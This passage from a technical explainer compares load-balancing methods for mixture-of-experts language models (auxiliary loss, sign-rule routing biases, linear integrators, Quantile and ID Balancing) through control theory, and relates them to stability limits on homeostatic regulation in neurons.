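Here f_i = n_i/(Tk) is the fraction of assignments that go to expert i, P_i is the router's average score for that expert over the batch, and α is a fixed coefficient. Hou and Yurtsever take this form from Switch Transformer, an early language model with experts. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula. The scores come from a softmax over the router's raw scores, or logits, z_i. The softmax is s_i = exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_j), so the resulting scores are positive and sum to 1 for each token.

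The fraction f_i is computed by counting, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with a unit's firing rate. Training therefore treats f_i as a constant and reduces the loss by changing P_i. The relative load error is e_i = (n̄ − n_i)/n̄, which is positive for an underloaded expert. Then E f_i = n_i/n̄ = 1 − e_i, and the loss becomes α Σ (1 − e_i)P_i.

Each token contributes 1/T of the average P_i, so the gradient on its score s_i is (α/T)(1 − e_i). Raising one logit raises that expert's score and lowers all the others:

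∂s_i/∂z_j = s_i(δ_ij − s_j), where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

The chain rule then gives the gradient on the logit of expert j:

∂L_bal/∂z_j = (α/T) s_j [(1 − e_j) − Σ s_i(1 − e_i)] = (α/T) s_j (ē − e_j), with ē = Σ s_i e_i.

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so it raises the logit of any expert whose error is above the token's score-weighted average ē and lowers the logits of the rest.

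Suppose that experts A, B, C and D receive 5, 2, 1 and 0 of eight tokens, with one expert per token. The equal share is 2, so the errors are −1.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. For a token with scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, ē is −0.4, and the four logits change in proportion to −0.44, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.14. Expert D received no tokens, yet its logit rises less than C's because the correction is multiplied by the score. The logit of an expert whose score is close to zero therefore changes very little.

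The correction for one expert also depends on the errors of the others, through ē. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, remove this dependence by adding each expert's own load error to the gradient on its scores. MaxVio within the small batches that processors handle at one time was 3.52 with this method and 4.71 with a balancing loss, at similar model quality. They trained each version only once.

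### Why the loss leaves a steady-state error

The correction from the balancing loss depends on the present load error and vanishes when the loads are equal, which suggests proportional control. Hou and Yurtsever point out a complication. Every correction adds to the router's weights, and accumulation normally means integral control. But the task gradient accumulates in the same weights, and training comes to rest only where the two cancel. If g is the task gradient on z_j, then at rest

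g + (α/T) s_j (ē − e_j) = 0, so e_j − ē = Tg/(α s_j).

If the task favours uneven loads, g is not zero at perfect balance, so the router cannot settle there. For a given g and s_j, doubling α halves the remaining error, but no finite α removes it. For the same reason, the penalties on a unit's activity did not bring it exactly to its target.

Hou and Yurtsever continued training OLMoE, an open language model, on computer code with different values of α. MaxVio was 4.43 for α = 0.01, 0.95 for α = 0.4 and 0.23 for α = 4. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.19 to 2.29 over the same range. The imbalance fell about 19-fold for a 400-fold increase in α, much less than the formula would predict for a constant g. This is expected because both g and the scores change as the router learns, and MaxVio also includes random variation between batches.

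Stronger evidence of a steady-state error is that the same expert tends to stay overloaded. Hou and Yurtsever computed MaxVio from the total loads over a long window and divided it by the average MaxVio of single batches. The ratio is 1 only if the same expert is busiest in every batch. In one training run with the balancing loss, the ratio was above 0.65 in every layer. With routing biases, it was below 0.25 in all but two layers, because the overload kept moving from one expert to another.

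### DeepSeek's routing bias

A coefficient that is too small barely balances the load, and one that is too large interferes with the task. *MoE World Tour*, a translation of a blog post by the researcher Jianlin Su, gives this as one of two reasons to replace the loss. The other is that the gradient comes from a substitute for the true load and may have side effects. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed a way around both problems at DeepSeek. Each expert has a bias b_i, which starts at zero:

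1. For every token, select the k experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i.
2. Weight the outputs of those experts by their scores s_i, without the biases.
3. After the batch, count each expert's load and set b_i ← b_i + u sign(n̄ − n_i).

The step size u is usually 0.001. The biases receive no gradient, and the rule adds no balancing gradient to the router's weights. The rule affects learning only by changing which experts process which tokens.

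After many batches, the bias b_i equals u times the number of batches in which the expert was underloaded, minus u times the number in which it was overloaded. The bias is therefore proportional to a running total of the signs of past errors. This is integral control, so it can keep the loads equal even when the router consistently scores some experts higher than others.

In one example, a router assigns the same eight tokens to four experts at every step, with one expert per token and u = 0.1. Expert A scores 0.9 on tokens 1 and 2, B scores 0.9 on tokens 6 and 7, and C scores 0.9 on token 8. A scores 0.80 on tokens 3, 4 and 5. C scores 0.65 on token 3, and D scores 0.58 on token 4 and 0.48 on token 5. All other scores are zero. After step 3, training lowers D's scores on tokens 4 and 5 by 0.3.

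| Step | Biases of A, B, C, D | Loads of A, B, C, D | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 4, after the change | −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −0.4, 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

At step 2, C's bias is 0.2 higher than A's, which is enough to overcome the gap of 0.15 on token 3 but not D's gap of 0.22 on token 4. At step 3, D's bias advantage is 0.4, and the layer assigns it both of its contested tokens. When the router's scores for D fall, the biases move further apart until the loads are equal again. An expert with no tokens is underloaded at every step, so its bias rises until the layer selects it.

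The rule uses the loads of the previous batch, so it responds one step late. A method called Expert Choice avoids this delay by giving every expert the same number of tokens from the current batch, choosing those that score highest for that expert. This guarantees balance without feedback. But a language model learns to predict the next token, and under Expert Choice a token's experts depend on the tokens after it. Wang and colleagues calculate that nine layers of 16 experts, with an average of two experts per token, could leak more than 50 bits about later text to each token, enough to identify the next one. When they assigned experts within groups of only 512 tokens, the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10 per cent.

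### How well the sign rule works

Wang and colleagues compared the rule with a balancing loss in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. With the rule, MaxVio was 0.04 in both models. With the loss, it was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger. They counted loads over about 70 million tokens, so most of the variation between batches averaged out. Perplexity was slightly better with the rule, at 9.50 instead of 9.56 in the smaller model and 7.92 instead of 7.97 in the larger.

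The sign rule does not always produce a better model than the balancing loss. In a model of 10.3 billion parameters, Teng and colleagues measured an average of 64.3 per cent on seven tests with the sign rule and 66.3 per cent with the balancing loss. They used a step of 0.01 for the sign rule, which Wang and colleagues had found too large. But the sign rule also did worse in a smaller model with the recommended step of 0.001, scoring 50.8 per cent against 54.0 per cent.

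A fixed step is a compromise between correcting imbalance quickly and keeping the biases steady. The bias moves by the same amount whether the loads are far apart or nearly equal, and it hardly ever stops, because thousands of tokens almost never divide exactly equally. Wang and colleagues found that a step of 0.0001 corrected early imbalance too slowly and that a step of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later in training. For another language model, Beam, the step was kept constant during warm-up and then gradually reduced to zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that this made routing significantly more stable.

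Using only the sign also makes the rule regulate the median load instead of the mean, because the bias stops drifting when an expert is underloaded as often as it is overloaded. Suppose an equal share is 100 tokens and an expert receives 90 in four batches out of five and 190 in the fifth. Its average load is 110, which is too high, but the rule raises its bias after four of the batches and lowers it after only one.

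A routing bias does not always prevent the load from concentrating on a few experts. This still happened in some layers of the language model Motif 3 during training. The engineers replaced the router weights and biases of each affected layer with those of a stable neighbouring layer, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports no further collapse.

### Load is a competition and firing rate is not

The sign rule is almost the same as the threshold rule of Robine and colleagues, which also makes adjustments in steps of 0.001. Both are integral controllers whose step size doesn't depend on the size of the error, and both still work when a unit or expert is silent.

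A neuron that lowers its threshold fires more without taking spikes from other neurons, though it may affect them through its synapses. But experts share a fixed total of tokens, so in the worked example both of D's tokens came from A. Each expert's regulator therefore also changes the loads that the other regulators control.

It follows that only the differences between routing biases matter. Adding 0.1 to the offset of every ReLU in a layer makes the whole layer more active, whereas adding 0.1 to every routing bias leaves each token with the same experts. (The sign rule can let all the biases drift together for this reason.)

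The experts' target loads also depend on one another. An engineer can choose a target firing rate for each unit separately, such as 10 per cent for one and 50 per cent for another, but the experts' target loads must add up to Tk. If each of the four experts had a target of three tokens, they would need 12 assignments from a batch that provides eight, so at least one would always be underloaded, whatever the biases.

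### Making the correction proportional to the error

The obvious alternative to the sign rule is to keep the size of the error:

b_i ← b_i + K_I e_i,

where K_I is the integral gain. In the four-expert example with K_I = 0.1, the first changes in bias are −0.15, 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and the loads go from 5, 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 2, 2 and 1. The next changes are only −0.05 for A and 0.05 for D, which is enough to equalize the loads. The corrections shrink as the error does.

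Wang and colleagues had already tried this linear integrator. It lowered MaxVio from 0.044 to between 0.028 and 0.040, depending on the gain, but raised perplexity from 9.50 to between 9.51 and 9.53, so they kept the sign rule. They used the same data mixture throughout training. Hou and Yurtsever asked what happens when the data change partway through training, which forces the regulator to find new biases.

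The models had 2.25 billion parameters and were trained from scratch for 33,000 steps, first on books and then, from the halfway point, on computer code. Each token was routed to an eighth of the experts. The table gives the average MaxVio over the last 2,000 steps, and perplexity for the model with 64 experts. Each result is an average of six runs, except the result without balancing, which comes from one run.

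| Method | 16 experts | 32 experts | 64 experts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 4.44 | 5.13 | 6.08 | 3.30 |
| Balancing loss | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.27 | 3.29 |
| Sign rule | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 3.31 |
| Linear integrator | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 3.30 |

With 64 experts, a MaxVio of 6.08 means that the busiest expert in a layer processed 88.5 per cent of the tokens. The busiest expert's share was 28.4 per cent with the loss, 22.5 per cent with the sign rule and 17.5 per cent with the linear integrator. Perfect balance would give 12.5 per cent. The ranking was the same when the first half of training used a mixture of six other kinds of text, or all seven kinds including code.

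The difference of 0.40 between the sign rule and the linear integrator is much larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.01. But the comparison somewhat favours the linear integrator, because Hou and Yurtsever chose its gain for the best balance on this same switch from books to code. They lowered the gain from 0.001 to 0.0001 as the number of experts rose from 16 to 64, but left the sign rule's step at 0.001. Softmax scores average 1/E, so a fixed step becomes larger relative to the scores as experts are added, which might explain part of the widening gap. However, at 64 experts they also tried a step of 0.0001 and could not distinguish the results from those at 0.001, so better tuning would probably not close the gap.

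The type of score may matter more. Wang and colleagues normally used a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately. For softmax scores, they replaced the sign rule with the linear integrator because a change in one expert's score affects all the others. Hou and Yurtsever's models use softmax, so their experiment tests the sign rule in a case where its inventors had already replaced it.

Better balance did not improve predictions in these runs, since perplexity was nearly the same for every method, even with no balancing. When Hou and Yurtsever continued training a finished model on new text, both kinds of routing bias also made it forget more than the loss did. At this scale, the main reason for tighter balance is speed.

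The experiments also tested a purely proportional routing bias, b_i = K_P e_i. At its best gain, its MaxVio was 2.86, about seven times that of the linear integrator, and 1.2 per cent of the experts were still dead. A dead expert has an error of 1 at every step, so proportional control gives it a constant bias of K_P. If K_P is smaller than the gap between the expert's score and the cutoff, the expert stays dead. Under integral control, the bias grows until it closes the gap.

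### Quantile Balancing

Feedback rules adjust biases by trial and error, whereas Quantile Balancing, which Su introduced in February 2026, calculates them from the scores. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Sun, 2025) had already treated balancing as an assignment problem, because both the loss and the sign rule reduce imbalance slowly at the start of training.

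For each token, let τ be the (k+1)th highest biased score, which an expert must exceed to be among the top k. Then τ − s_i is the bias that expert i needs to win that token. An equal share is a fraction k/E of the tokens, so the method sets

b_i ← the k/E quantile of τ − s_i over all tokens in the batch,

and then subtracts the average bias from every expert. If an expert should win two of eight tokens and the biases it needs are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26 and four larger values, any bias between 0.12 and 0.20 will do. The calculation takes one step however far off the old bias was, and it has no gain to tune. It is only approximate, because it holds the cutoffs fixed while every other expert's bias is changing too, and because the next batch contains different tokens.

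Kimi K3 uses this method. When many processors share a batch, each has only part of the scores, and the average of their quantiles is generally not the quantile of the whole batch. Kimi's engineers therefore combine histograms from all the processors. Neitemeier and colleagues compute the exact quantile with two rounds of counting. In a model with 256 experts per layer, the exact quantile gave a MaxVio of 0.74 in the worst layer, compared with 0.92 for averaged quantiles. Each result again comes from a single run.

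In *ID Balancing*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, classify Quantile Balancing as a generalized form of proportional control because it sets each bias from the current batch and does not add up past load errors.

This describes Quantile Balancing's memory well, but it could mislead about the steady state. If the loads are already equal and the scores do not change, the calculation returns the present biases and the loads stay equal, so the method does not have the steady-state error of a proportional controller. It is closer to a one-off correction, recalculated after every batch by using the scores to predict each bias's effect.

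### ID Balancing

Jin and colleagues' own method combines the linear integrator with a term that responds to a worsening error:

b_i ← b_i + K_I e_i + K_D g_i Δe_i.

Here Δe_i is the change in the error since the previous batch. The gate g_i is 1 if the error has moved further from zero on the same side, and 0 otherwise. If an expert's error goes from −0.5 to −0.8, the expert gets an extra correction of −0.3K_D. If the error goes from −0.8 to −0.5, the expert gets no extra correction. Both gains are normally 0.006. The method subtracts the average bias after each update.

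The main test used a model of 18.9 billion parameters with 768 experts per layer, three of which process each token. An equal share is therefore one token in 256, and the highest possible MaxVio is 255. Each model trained on 120 billion tokens, whichever method it used. The table also includes MinVio, the shortfall of the least-used expert as a fraction of the equal share, which is 1 if that expert receives no tokens. The worst MaxVio is the highest in any layer at any step.

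| Method | Worst MaxVio | Average MaxVio | MaxVio, last 1,000 steps | Average MinVio | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 70.76 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 0.62 | 1.7527 |
| Sign rule | 211.19 | 1.94 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.7426 |
| Quantile Balancing | 31.11 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 1.7432 |
| Linear integrator | 14.96 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.7431 |
| ID Balancing | 15.33 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.7426 |

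At its worst, the sign rule let one expert receive 83 per cent of all tokens in a batch. Its fixed steps were too small for the severe imbalance early in training, although it later caught up with Quantile Balancing. The linear integrator alone reduced the worst case to 14.96, so nearly all of ID Balancing's advantage comes from its integral term. This term is older than either paper. Jin and colleagues show that the rule in LongCat-Flash, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Meituan, takes the same form when all its experts are ordinary.

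Quantile Balancing did better in some other tests. With 5 or 10 experts per token, it had a slightly lower average MaxVio than ID Balancing but a higher worst-case MaxVio. In a run with 10 experts per token and a constant learning rate 2.3 times the usual peak, MaxVio over the last 1,000 steps was 0.50 for Quantile Balancing, 0.64 for ID Balancing, 1.38 for the sign rule and 3.14 for the balancing loss. When the balancing loss's coefficient α was raised to ten times its usual value, MaxVio exceeded 50 and the run ended early.

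The effect on quality was again small. After 560 billion tokens of training, a larger model that used 10 of 768 experts per token averaged 58.7 per cent on nine benchmarks with ID Balancing, 58.6 with Quantile Balancing, 58.5 with the sign rule and 58.1 with the balancing loss.

### The dispute over the derivative term

Hou and Yurtsever conclude that a derivative term does not help a load balancer, while Jin and colleagues include one in theirs.

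Hou and Yurtsever argue that a good regulator should not respond to noise in an expert's load, which varies because each batch contains different text. A correction takes effect on the next batch, when that variation has already gone. If the error alternates between 1 and −1, successive errors cancel under integral control, and the bias only moves between 0 and K_I. A derivative term contributes a swing between −2K_D and 2K_D.

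Their measurements fit this. With 64 experts, the linear integrator alone reached a MaxVio of 0.40 after the switch to code. Adding a derivative term with the same gain raised it to 0.52, and making that term's gain ten times larger raised it to 1.47. A derivative term alone barely improved on no balancing at the two smaller gains. At the largest gain, it left 37 per cent of the experts dead, because an expert whose load stays at zero has a constant error and so gets no correction.

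Jin and colleagues argue that an integral term responds the same way to a growing error and a shrinking one of the same size, although the growing one is more urgent. Their derivative term lowered average MaxVio from 2.00 to 1.93 over the first 1,000 steps and from 0.91 to 0.86 over the next 4,000. But it raised the average from 0.89 to 0.97 in an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead. They give no error bars, and differences this small could be due to chance.

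The two papers test different terms. Hou and Yurtsever recalculate the derivative part of the bias after every batch, so an old change has no lasting effect, whereas Jin and colleagues add each change to the bias permanently. Without the gate, these changes would add up to the current error, making the term proportional control. Hou and Yurtsever also tested that combination, which raised MaxVio from 0.40 to at least 0.46.

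The gate makes the term behave differently again. Suppose that an expert's error goes from 0 to −0.2, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, and set both derivative gains to 1:

| Error | Hou and Yurtsever's term | Accumulated changes without the gate | Jin and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

An ordinary derivative term opposes the integral term whenever the error is shrinking, but the gated term acts only in the same direction as the integral term, so it works much like a temporary increase in the integral gain. Jin and colleagues' results make this plausible. When they removed the derivative term and raised K_I from 0.006 to 0.009, the average MaxVio fell from 0.80 to 0.79, about as much as the derivative term had lowered it, although the worst case rose from 15 to 20.

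The amount of noise probably differed as well. Hou and Yurtsever trained on batches of 32,768 tokens from only 16 sequences. A typical expert's load varied by about 300 tokens around an equal share of 4,096, five times as much as random assignment would produce. Jin and colleagues used 1,024 sequences and about 4 million tokens per batch. The text in such a large batch varies less from one step to the next, so a derivative term would pass less noise into the biases.

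The papers also measured different stages of training. Hou and Yurtsever scored the last 2,000 steps before the switch and the last 2,000 steps of training, so their scores leave out the burst of imbalance just after the switch, when a derivative term is most likely to help. Jin and colleagues saw a benefit from the derivative term in the first 5,000 steps. In the last 1,000 steps, their model was slightly better balanced without it (0.69 against 0.70).

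Nobody has yet tried the gated term with small, noisy batches, or an ordinary derivative term with large batches. Hou and Yurtsever acknowledge that a derivative term might still be useful if it acted on a smoothed load error.

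## Speed, delay and oscillation

A late correction can push a quantity past its target because the error it responds to has since changed. A regulated system is stable if the effects of a small disturbance die away. The measured quantity may return directly to its steady value, or it may swing around that value by less each time, which is called a damped oscillation. In a sustained oscillation, the swings never die away. In a linear model of an unstable system, the swings grow forever, but in practice some limit, such as a neuron's maximum firing rate, stops the growth and leaves a sustained oscillation.

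### Gain, sensitivity and delay

Sensitivity is how far the measured quantity moves per unit of correction. Gain times sensitivity gives the loop strength a, the fraction of an error that one correction removes. For an integral regulator that acts once per step,

next error = (1 − a) × present error.

Suppose a unit's target rate is 5 and a disturbance has raised its rate to 6:

| Loop strength a | Rate at successive steps | Behaviour |
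|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 5.5, 5.25, 5.13, 5.06 | direct return |
| 1 | 6, 5, 5, 5, 5 | return in one step |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.5, 5.25, 4.88, 5.06 | damped oscillation |
| 2 | 6, 4, 6, 4, 6 | sustained oscillation |
| 2.5 | 6, 3.5, 7.25, 1.63, 10.06 | growing oscillation |

The loop is stable for any a between 0 and 2, and it never overshoots if a is at most 1.

Now let every correction take effect one step later:

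next error = present error − a × previous error.

The stability limit on a falls from 2 to 1, and the limit for avoiding overshoot falls from 1 to 1/4. With a = 0.5, which did not overshoot before, the rate now goes 6, 6, 5.5, 5, 4.75, 4.75 before it rises again. It reaches the target of 5 on the fourth value, but the next correction is based on the earlier 5.5 and pushes it below the target. With a = 1, the rate repeats 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 5 forever. With ten extra steps of delay, the two limits are about 0.15 and 0.035.

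An engineer chooses the gain but usually not the sensitivity. For a routing bias, the sensitivity depends on how many tokens have nearly equal scores for competing experts, and that number changes as the router learns.

### Fixed steps and running averages

DeepSeek's sign rule cannot settle because its step size is fixed. If each correction moves the rate by 0.4, the rate falls from 6 to 5.6, 5.2 and 4.8, then alternates between 5.2 and 4.8. With one extra step of delay, it swings between 4.4 and 5.6. An advantage of the fixed step is that corrections cannot grow with the error. When Hou and Yurtsever raised the settings of both rules far above their useful range, the sign rule harmed the model's predictions less than the linear integrator did.

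Engineers often smooth a noisy measurement with a running average that gives each new value weight β and the old average weight 1 − β. The smoothing adds delay. In the threshold rule of Robine and colleagues, β is 0.01, so the data in the average have a mean age of 99 batches.

Adding a running average to a linear integrator with one extra step of delay leaves the loop stable for a gain a below 1, but lowers the limit for avoiding overshoot from 1/4 to β/4, which is 0.0025 for β = 0.01. With that β and a = 0.1, the rate swings around its target with a period of about 200 steps, and each upward swing is about 40 per cent as high as the last. An integrator with a low gain averages out noise by itself, so putting a running average in front of it may do more harm than good.

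### Why homeostasis may have to be slow

Harnack, Pelko and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of Neuronal Networks with Homeostatic Regulation*, asked whether neurons regulate their excitability slowly because faster regulation would be unstable. Their model neuron has three equations:

τ_1 dr_1/dt = −r_1 + g(u − θ)

τ_2 dr_2/dt = −r_2 + r_1

τ_3 dθ/dt = r_2 − r_goal

In the first equation, the firing rate r_1 follows the input u minus the threshold θ, with a time constant τ_1 of 10 milliseconds. The second describes a sensor, probably calcium, that averages the rate over τ_2 = 50 milliseconds. The third describes integral control, which raises the threshold while the average r_2 is above its target. The integration time τ_3 is an inverse gain, so a long τ_3 makes the correction weak and slow.

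For small disturbances, a straight line of slope α can replace the curve g. The loop is then stable if

τ_3 > α τ_1 τ_2/(τ_1 + τ_2).

With α = 1, the limit is 500/60, or about 8 milliseconds. The limit exists because the correction lags by an amount that depends on frequency. An integrator's output lags a quarter of a cycle behind its input. For swings with a period of about 140 milliseconds, the neuron and the sensor together add another quarter. The correction then arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the deviation it should oppose. If τ_3 is below the limit, the correction is strong enough at that frequency to make the swings grow.

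To avoid damped oscillation as well, τ_3 must be at least 220 milliseconds, which is still extremely fast for homeostasis. Nothing in this model therefore requires the regulation of a single neuron to take hours.

A network does. Harnack and colleagues summarize the strength of its recurrent connections in a number w, which is 0 for unconnected neurons and must be below 1 for activity to be stable without homeostasis. Recurrent excitation prolongs activity, so the network's time constant is τ_1/(1 − w). The stability condition becomes

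τ_3 > [α/(1 − w)] × τ_1 τ_2/[τ_1 + (1 − w)τ_2].

| System | w | Shortest stable τ_3 | Shortest τ_3 without oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone neuron | 0 | 8 milliseconds | 220 milliseconds |
| Network with a time constant of 1 second | 0.99 | 4.8 seconds | 420 seconds |
| Network with a time constant of 10 seconds | 0.999 | 50 seconds | 11 hours |

For strongly recurrent networks, the last column grows as the square of the network's time constant. At w = 0.99, the network responds 100 times more slowly than a lone neuron, and a lasting change in threshold moves its firing rate 100 times further. The slower response and the greater sensitivity each require a lower gain.

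Homeostasis can thus destabilize a network that would be stable without it. With τ_3 fixed at half a second, a simulated network was steady without recurrent connections, showed damped oscillations at w = 0.8 and oscillated indefinitely at w = 0.95. Turning the external input on or off hardly affected these oscillations. Even damped oscillations can interfere with a network's ability to add up evidence over time. A network with a time constant of 1 second can do this, but with τ_3 = 7 seconds its response to a brief pulse swung back and forth and hid the sum. With τ_3 = 420 seconds, the response was close to ideal.

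The researchers then tested several changes that might have removed the instability. Random noise made the fluctuations larger and left the limit on w unchanged. Varying the time constants from neuron to neuron helped in some simulated networks and hurt in others. The problem also appeared in a network of 16,000 spiking neurons, where the linear formula underestimated the limit, giving 64 milliseconds when the simulation needed about 240. A stricter criterion, which takes the curvature of g into account, gave 380 milliseconds.

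Real homeostasis has more stages than this model, such as making ion channels and transporting them to the membrane. Extra stages slow the feedback down, but they also add lag, which made it less stable in most of the cases that Harnack and colleagues tried. In a network with w = 0.99, adding a 50-millisecond stage roughly doubled the required τ_3, to 9.5 seconds. Doubling the network's time constant as well raised it to 19.5 seconds. The most stable arrangement has fast intermediate stages and one slow integrator at the end, and the researchers predict that neurons are built this way.

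A second regulator working in parallel on the same error also makes the loop less stable, even if it is slower than the first. The gains of two integrators add, so two loops with τ_3 = 6 seconds act like one with τ_3 = 3 seconds. In the network that needs a τ_3 of at least 4.8 seconds, either loop would be stable alone, but the two together would not.

The model shows that stability could require homeostasis to take hours, but it does not show that stability is the reason homeostasis is this slow. The figure of 11 hours depends on a network time constant of 10 seconds, which the researchers consider realistic for working memory. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds, their formula gives only about 5 seconds. A slow stage inside the cell would have a larger effect. When one lag is much longer than the others, the integration time needed to avoid overshoot is about four times that lag, multiplied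 by the sensitivity. If making and delivering channels took an hour, even a lone neuron with a sensitivity of 1 would need an integration time of about four hours.

Harnack and colleagues knew of no experiment that had found damped oscillations in homeostatic recovery, although averaging over many cells could have hidden them.

### Why learning may need fast compensation

The synapses in that model never change. When synapses change through Hebbian plasticity, a deviation in firing can grow by itself, and a correction that is too slow cannot stop the growth.

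With one synapse and a constant input of 1, the sliding-threshold rule for the firing rate y becomes

dy/dt = η y (y − ȳ²/κ),

where κ is the set point and ȳ is an average of y over a time τ. Near the set point, a small deviation would grow at the rate ηκ if ȳ stayed constant. Including the changes in ȳ, the system is stable only if

τ < 1/(ηκ).

If Hebbian plasticity alone would multiply a deviation by e (about 2.7) every 20 seconds, the average must respond in under 20 seconds. If it takes slightly longer than that, the rate oscillates with growing swings. Oscillation can therefore mean that a regulator is too slow, as well as that it is too fast. *Models of Metaplasticity* reports oscillating synaptic strengths in most of the models it reviews when homeostasis is much slower than Hebbian change, especially when the homeostatic force is strong.

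How quickly homeostasis must act depends on how fast real synapses learn. In *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013) simulated recurrent networks with a learning rule based on spike timing. Activity stayed stable only if homeostasis detected changes in firing within seconds to minutes, and a simplified mathematical model of the network gave the same result. In a later review, Zenke and Gerstner say that any published value for this limit could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, but probably not by 100. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a process that takes days would still be too slow even if the limit were wrong by a factor of 10.

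Fast regulation towards a single target creates its own problems for signalling and learning. If synapses compensate within 2 seconds, a neuron can still signal a stimulus that lasts half a second, but its response fades if the stimulus lasts more than 5 seconds. The neuron can also lose what it has learned. Zenke and Gerstner simulated a neuron with 400 inputs that fired steadily at 2 spikes per second and 40 that sometimes rose to 10 or 20. When the sliding threshold depended on activity averaged over an hour, all the synapses reached their limits. When it depended on activity averaged over 10 seconds, the firing rate stayed under control, but the synapses from the 40 informative inputs ended up weaker than the rest.

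### Two limits on speed

The arguments start from different premises:

| | Harnack and colleagues | Zenke and Gerstner |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | fixed | changing through Hebbian plasticity |
| Activity without regulation | stable | runs away |
| Cause of instability | strong corrections that arrive late | growth that outpaces the corrections |
| Requirement | slow compared with the network's lag | fast compared with learning |

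Both conclusions can be true, because one sets an upper limit on speed and the other a lower limit. In a network with a time constant of 1 second, a single regulator might satisfy both limits, since an integration time of several minutes would avoid oscillation and might be just fast enough for learning. With a time constant of 10 seconds, it could satisfy both only if damped oscillations were acceptable. This comparison is rough, because the limit applies to the integration time in one model and to the averaging time in the other.

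Zenke and Gerstner's solution combines fast processes, which act only when activity leaves a permitted range, with slow homeostasis, which adjusts the neuron over hours. In their example, strong firing quickly weakens a neuron's synapses, including those inactive at the time. At very low activity, a second fast process strengthens synapses that receive input. Between these extremes, neither process has much effect, so the neuron can respond freely to its inputs. A simulated network with these rules learned four patterns and could recall them while its synapses kept changing.

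The fast processes alone would leave some neurons useless, because a neuron that never fires may never learn to fire, and one that responds to everything carries no information. Slow homeostasis can correct both problems. It can act slowly because the fast processes already prevent runaway activity.

Other models assign the fast and slow roles differently. In *Unsupervised Learning of Persistent and Sequential Activity*, each connection is the product of a Hebbian part that changes within seconds and a homeostatic part that takes tens to hundreds of seconds, which is still much faster than synaptic scaling, which takes hours. *Stability and learning in excitatory synapses by nonlinear inhibitory plasticity* gives the fast role to inhibitory synapses. However, *Paradoxical self-sustained dynamics emerge from orchestrated excitatory and inhibitory homeostatic plasticity rules* finds that standard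 homeostatic rules for excitatory and inhibitory neurons are stable together only in a narrow range of settings.

Experiments only partly support the fast half of this scheme. Experimenters have seen activity in one set of synapses weaken others on the same neuron, sometimes quickly. Zenke and Gerstner acknowledge that they have little data on when this happens, and that the process that strengthens synapses at low activity is hypothetical.

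### What carries over to training

The stability conditions apply to any loop described by the same equations, whether in neurons or in network training. In both, more lag or more sensitivity requires a lower gain, and parallel integrators acting on the same error add their gains. The integration time should also be at least four times the longest lag. For a running average, the lag is 1/β steps, so this rule gives the limit of β/4.

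The time constants do not carry over to network training, because the 8 milliseconds and 420 seconds depend on how fast neurons and calcium respond. There is also no direct counterpart to w in a layer of experts, where a token passes through once and activity does not circulate. The idea that training should regulate activity slowly because the brain does is therefore only an analogy. A routing bias lags by one batch, so a regulator that takes a hundred batches is already slow relative to that lag.

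The need to outpace learning has a counterpart in neural network training, because a router also reinforces its own choices. Zenke and Gerstner's scheme makes no correction inside its permitted range, and Robine and colleagues' threshold rule makes none inside its wider bands, but there is no mathematical reason for the two to use similar limits.

### A guarantee for the sign rule

Han and Zhong prove that under the sign rule, with E experts, each expert's load eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of an equal share and stays within that range. In their experiments, each of the 262,144 tokens in a batch went to 6 of 64 experts. An equal share was therefore 24,576 tokens, and the range would be 63 tokens either side, or about 0.3 per cent.

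The proof relies on each update moving few tokens. A token switches from one expert to another when the difference between the experts' biases exceeds the difference between the token's scores for them. One update changes the bias difference by at most twice the step size u. If no two tokens have score differences within 2u of each other, at most one token can move between any pair of experts per update, so no expert's load changes by more than E − 1. Since an overloaded expert never gains tokens and an underloaded one never loses them, a load inside the band cannot leave it.

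The theorem requires the router's scores to stay fixed, with no ties, and the step u to be smaller than half the smallest gap between two tokens' score differences. The last condition is very strict. If 262,144 score differences were spread at random between −1 and 1, the closest two would typically be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ apart, so u would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The usual step is 0.001. With a step small enough for the theorem, moving two biases 0.1 apart would take more than three billion updates. The theorem shows why the rule moves loads in the right direction, but it doesn't rule out oscillation at the step sizes engineers use.

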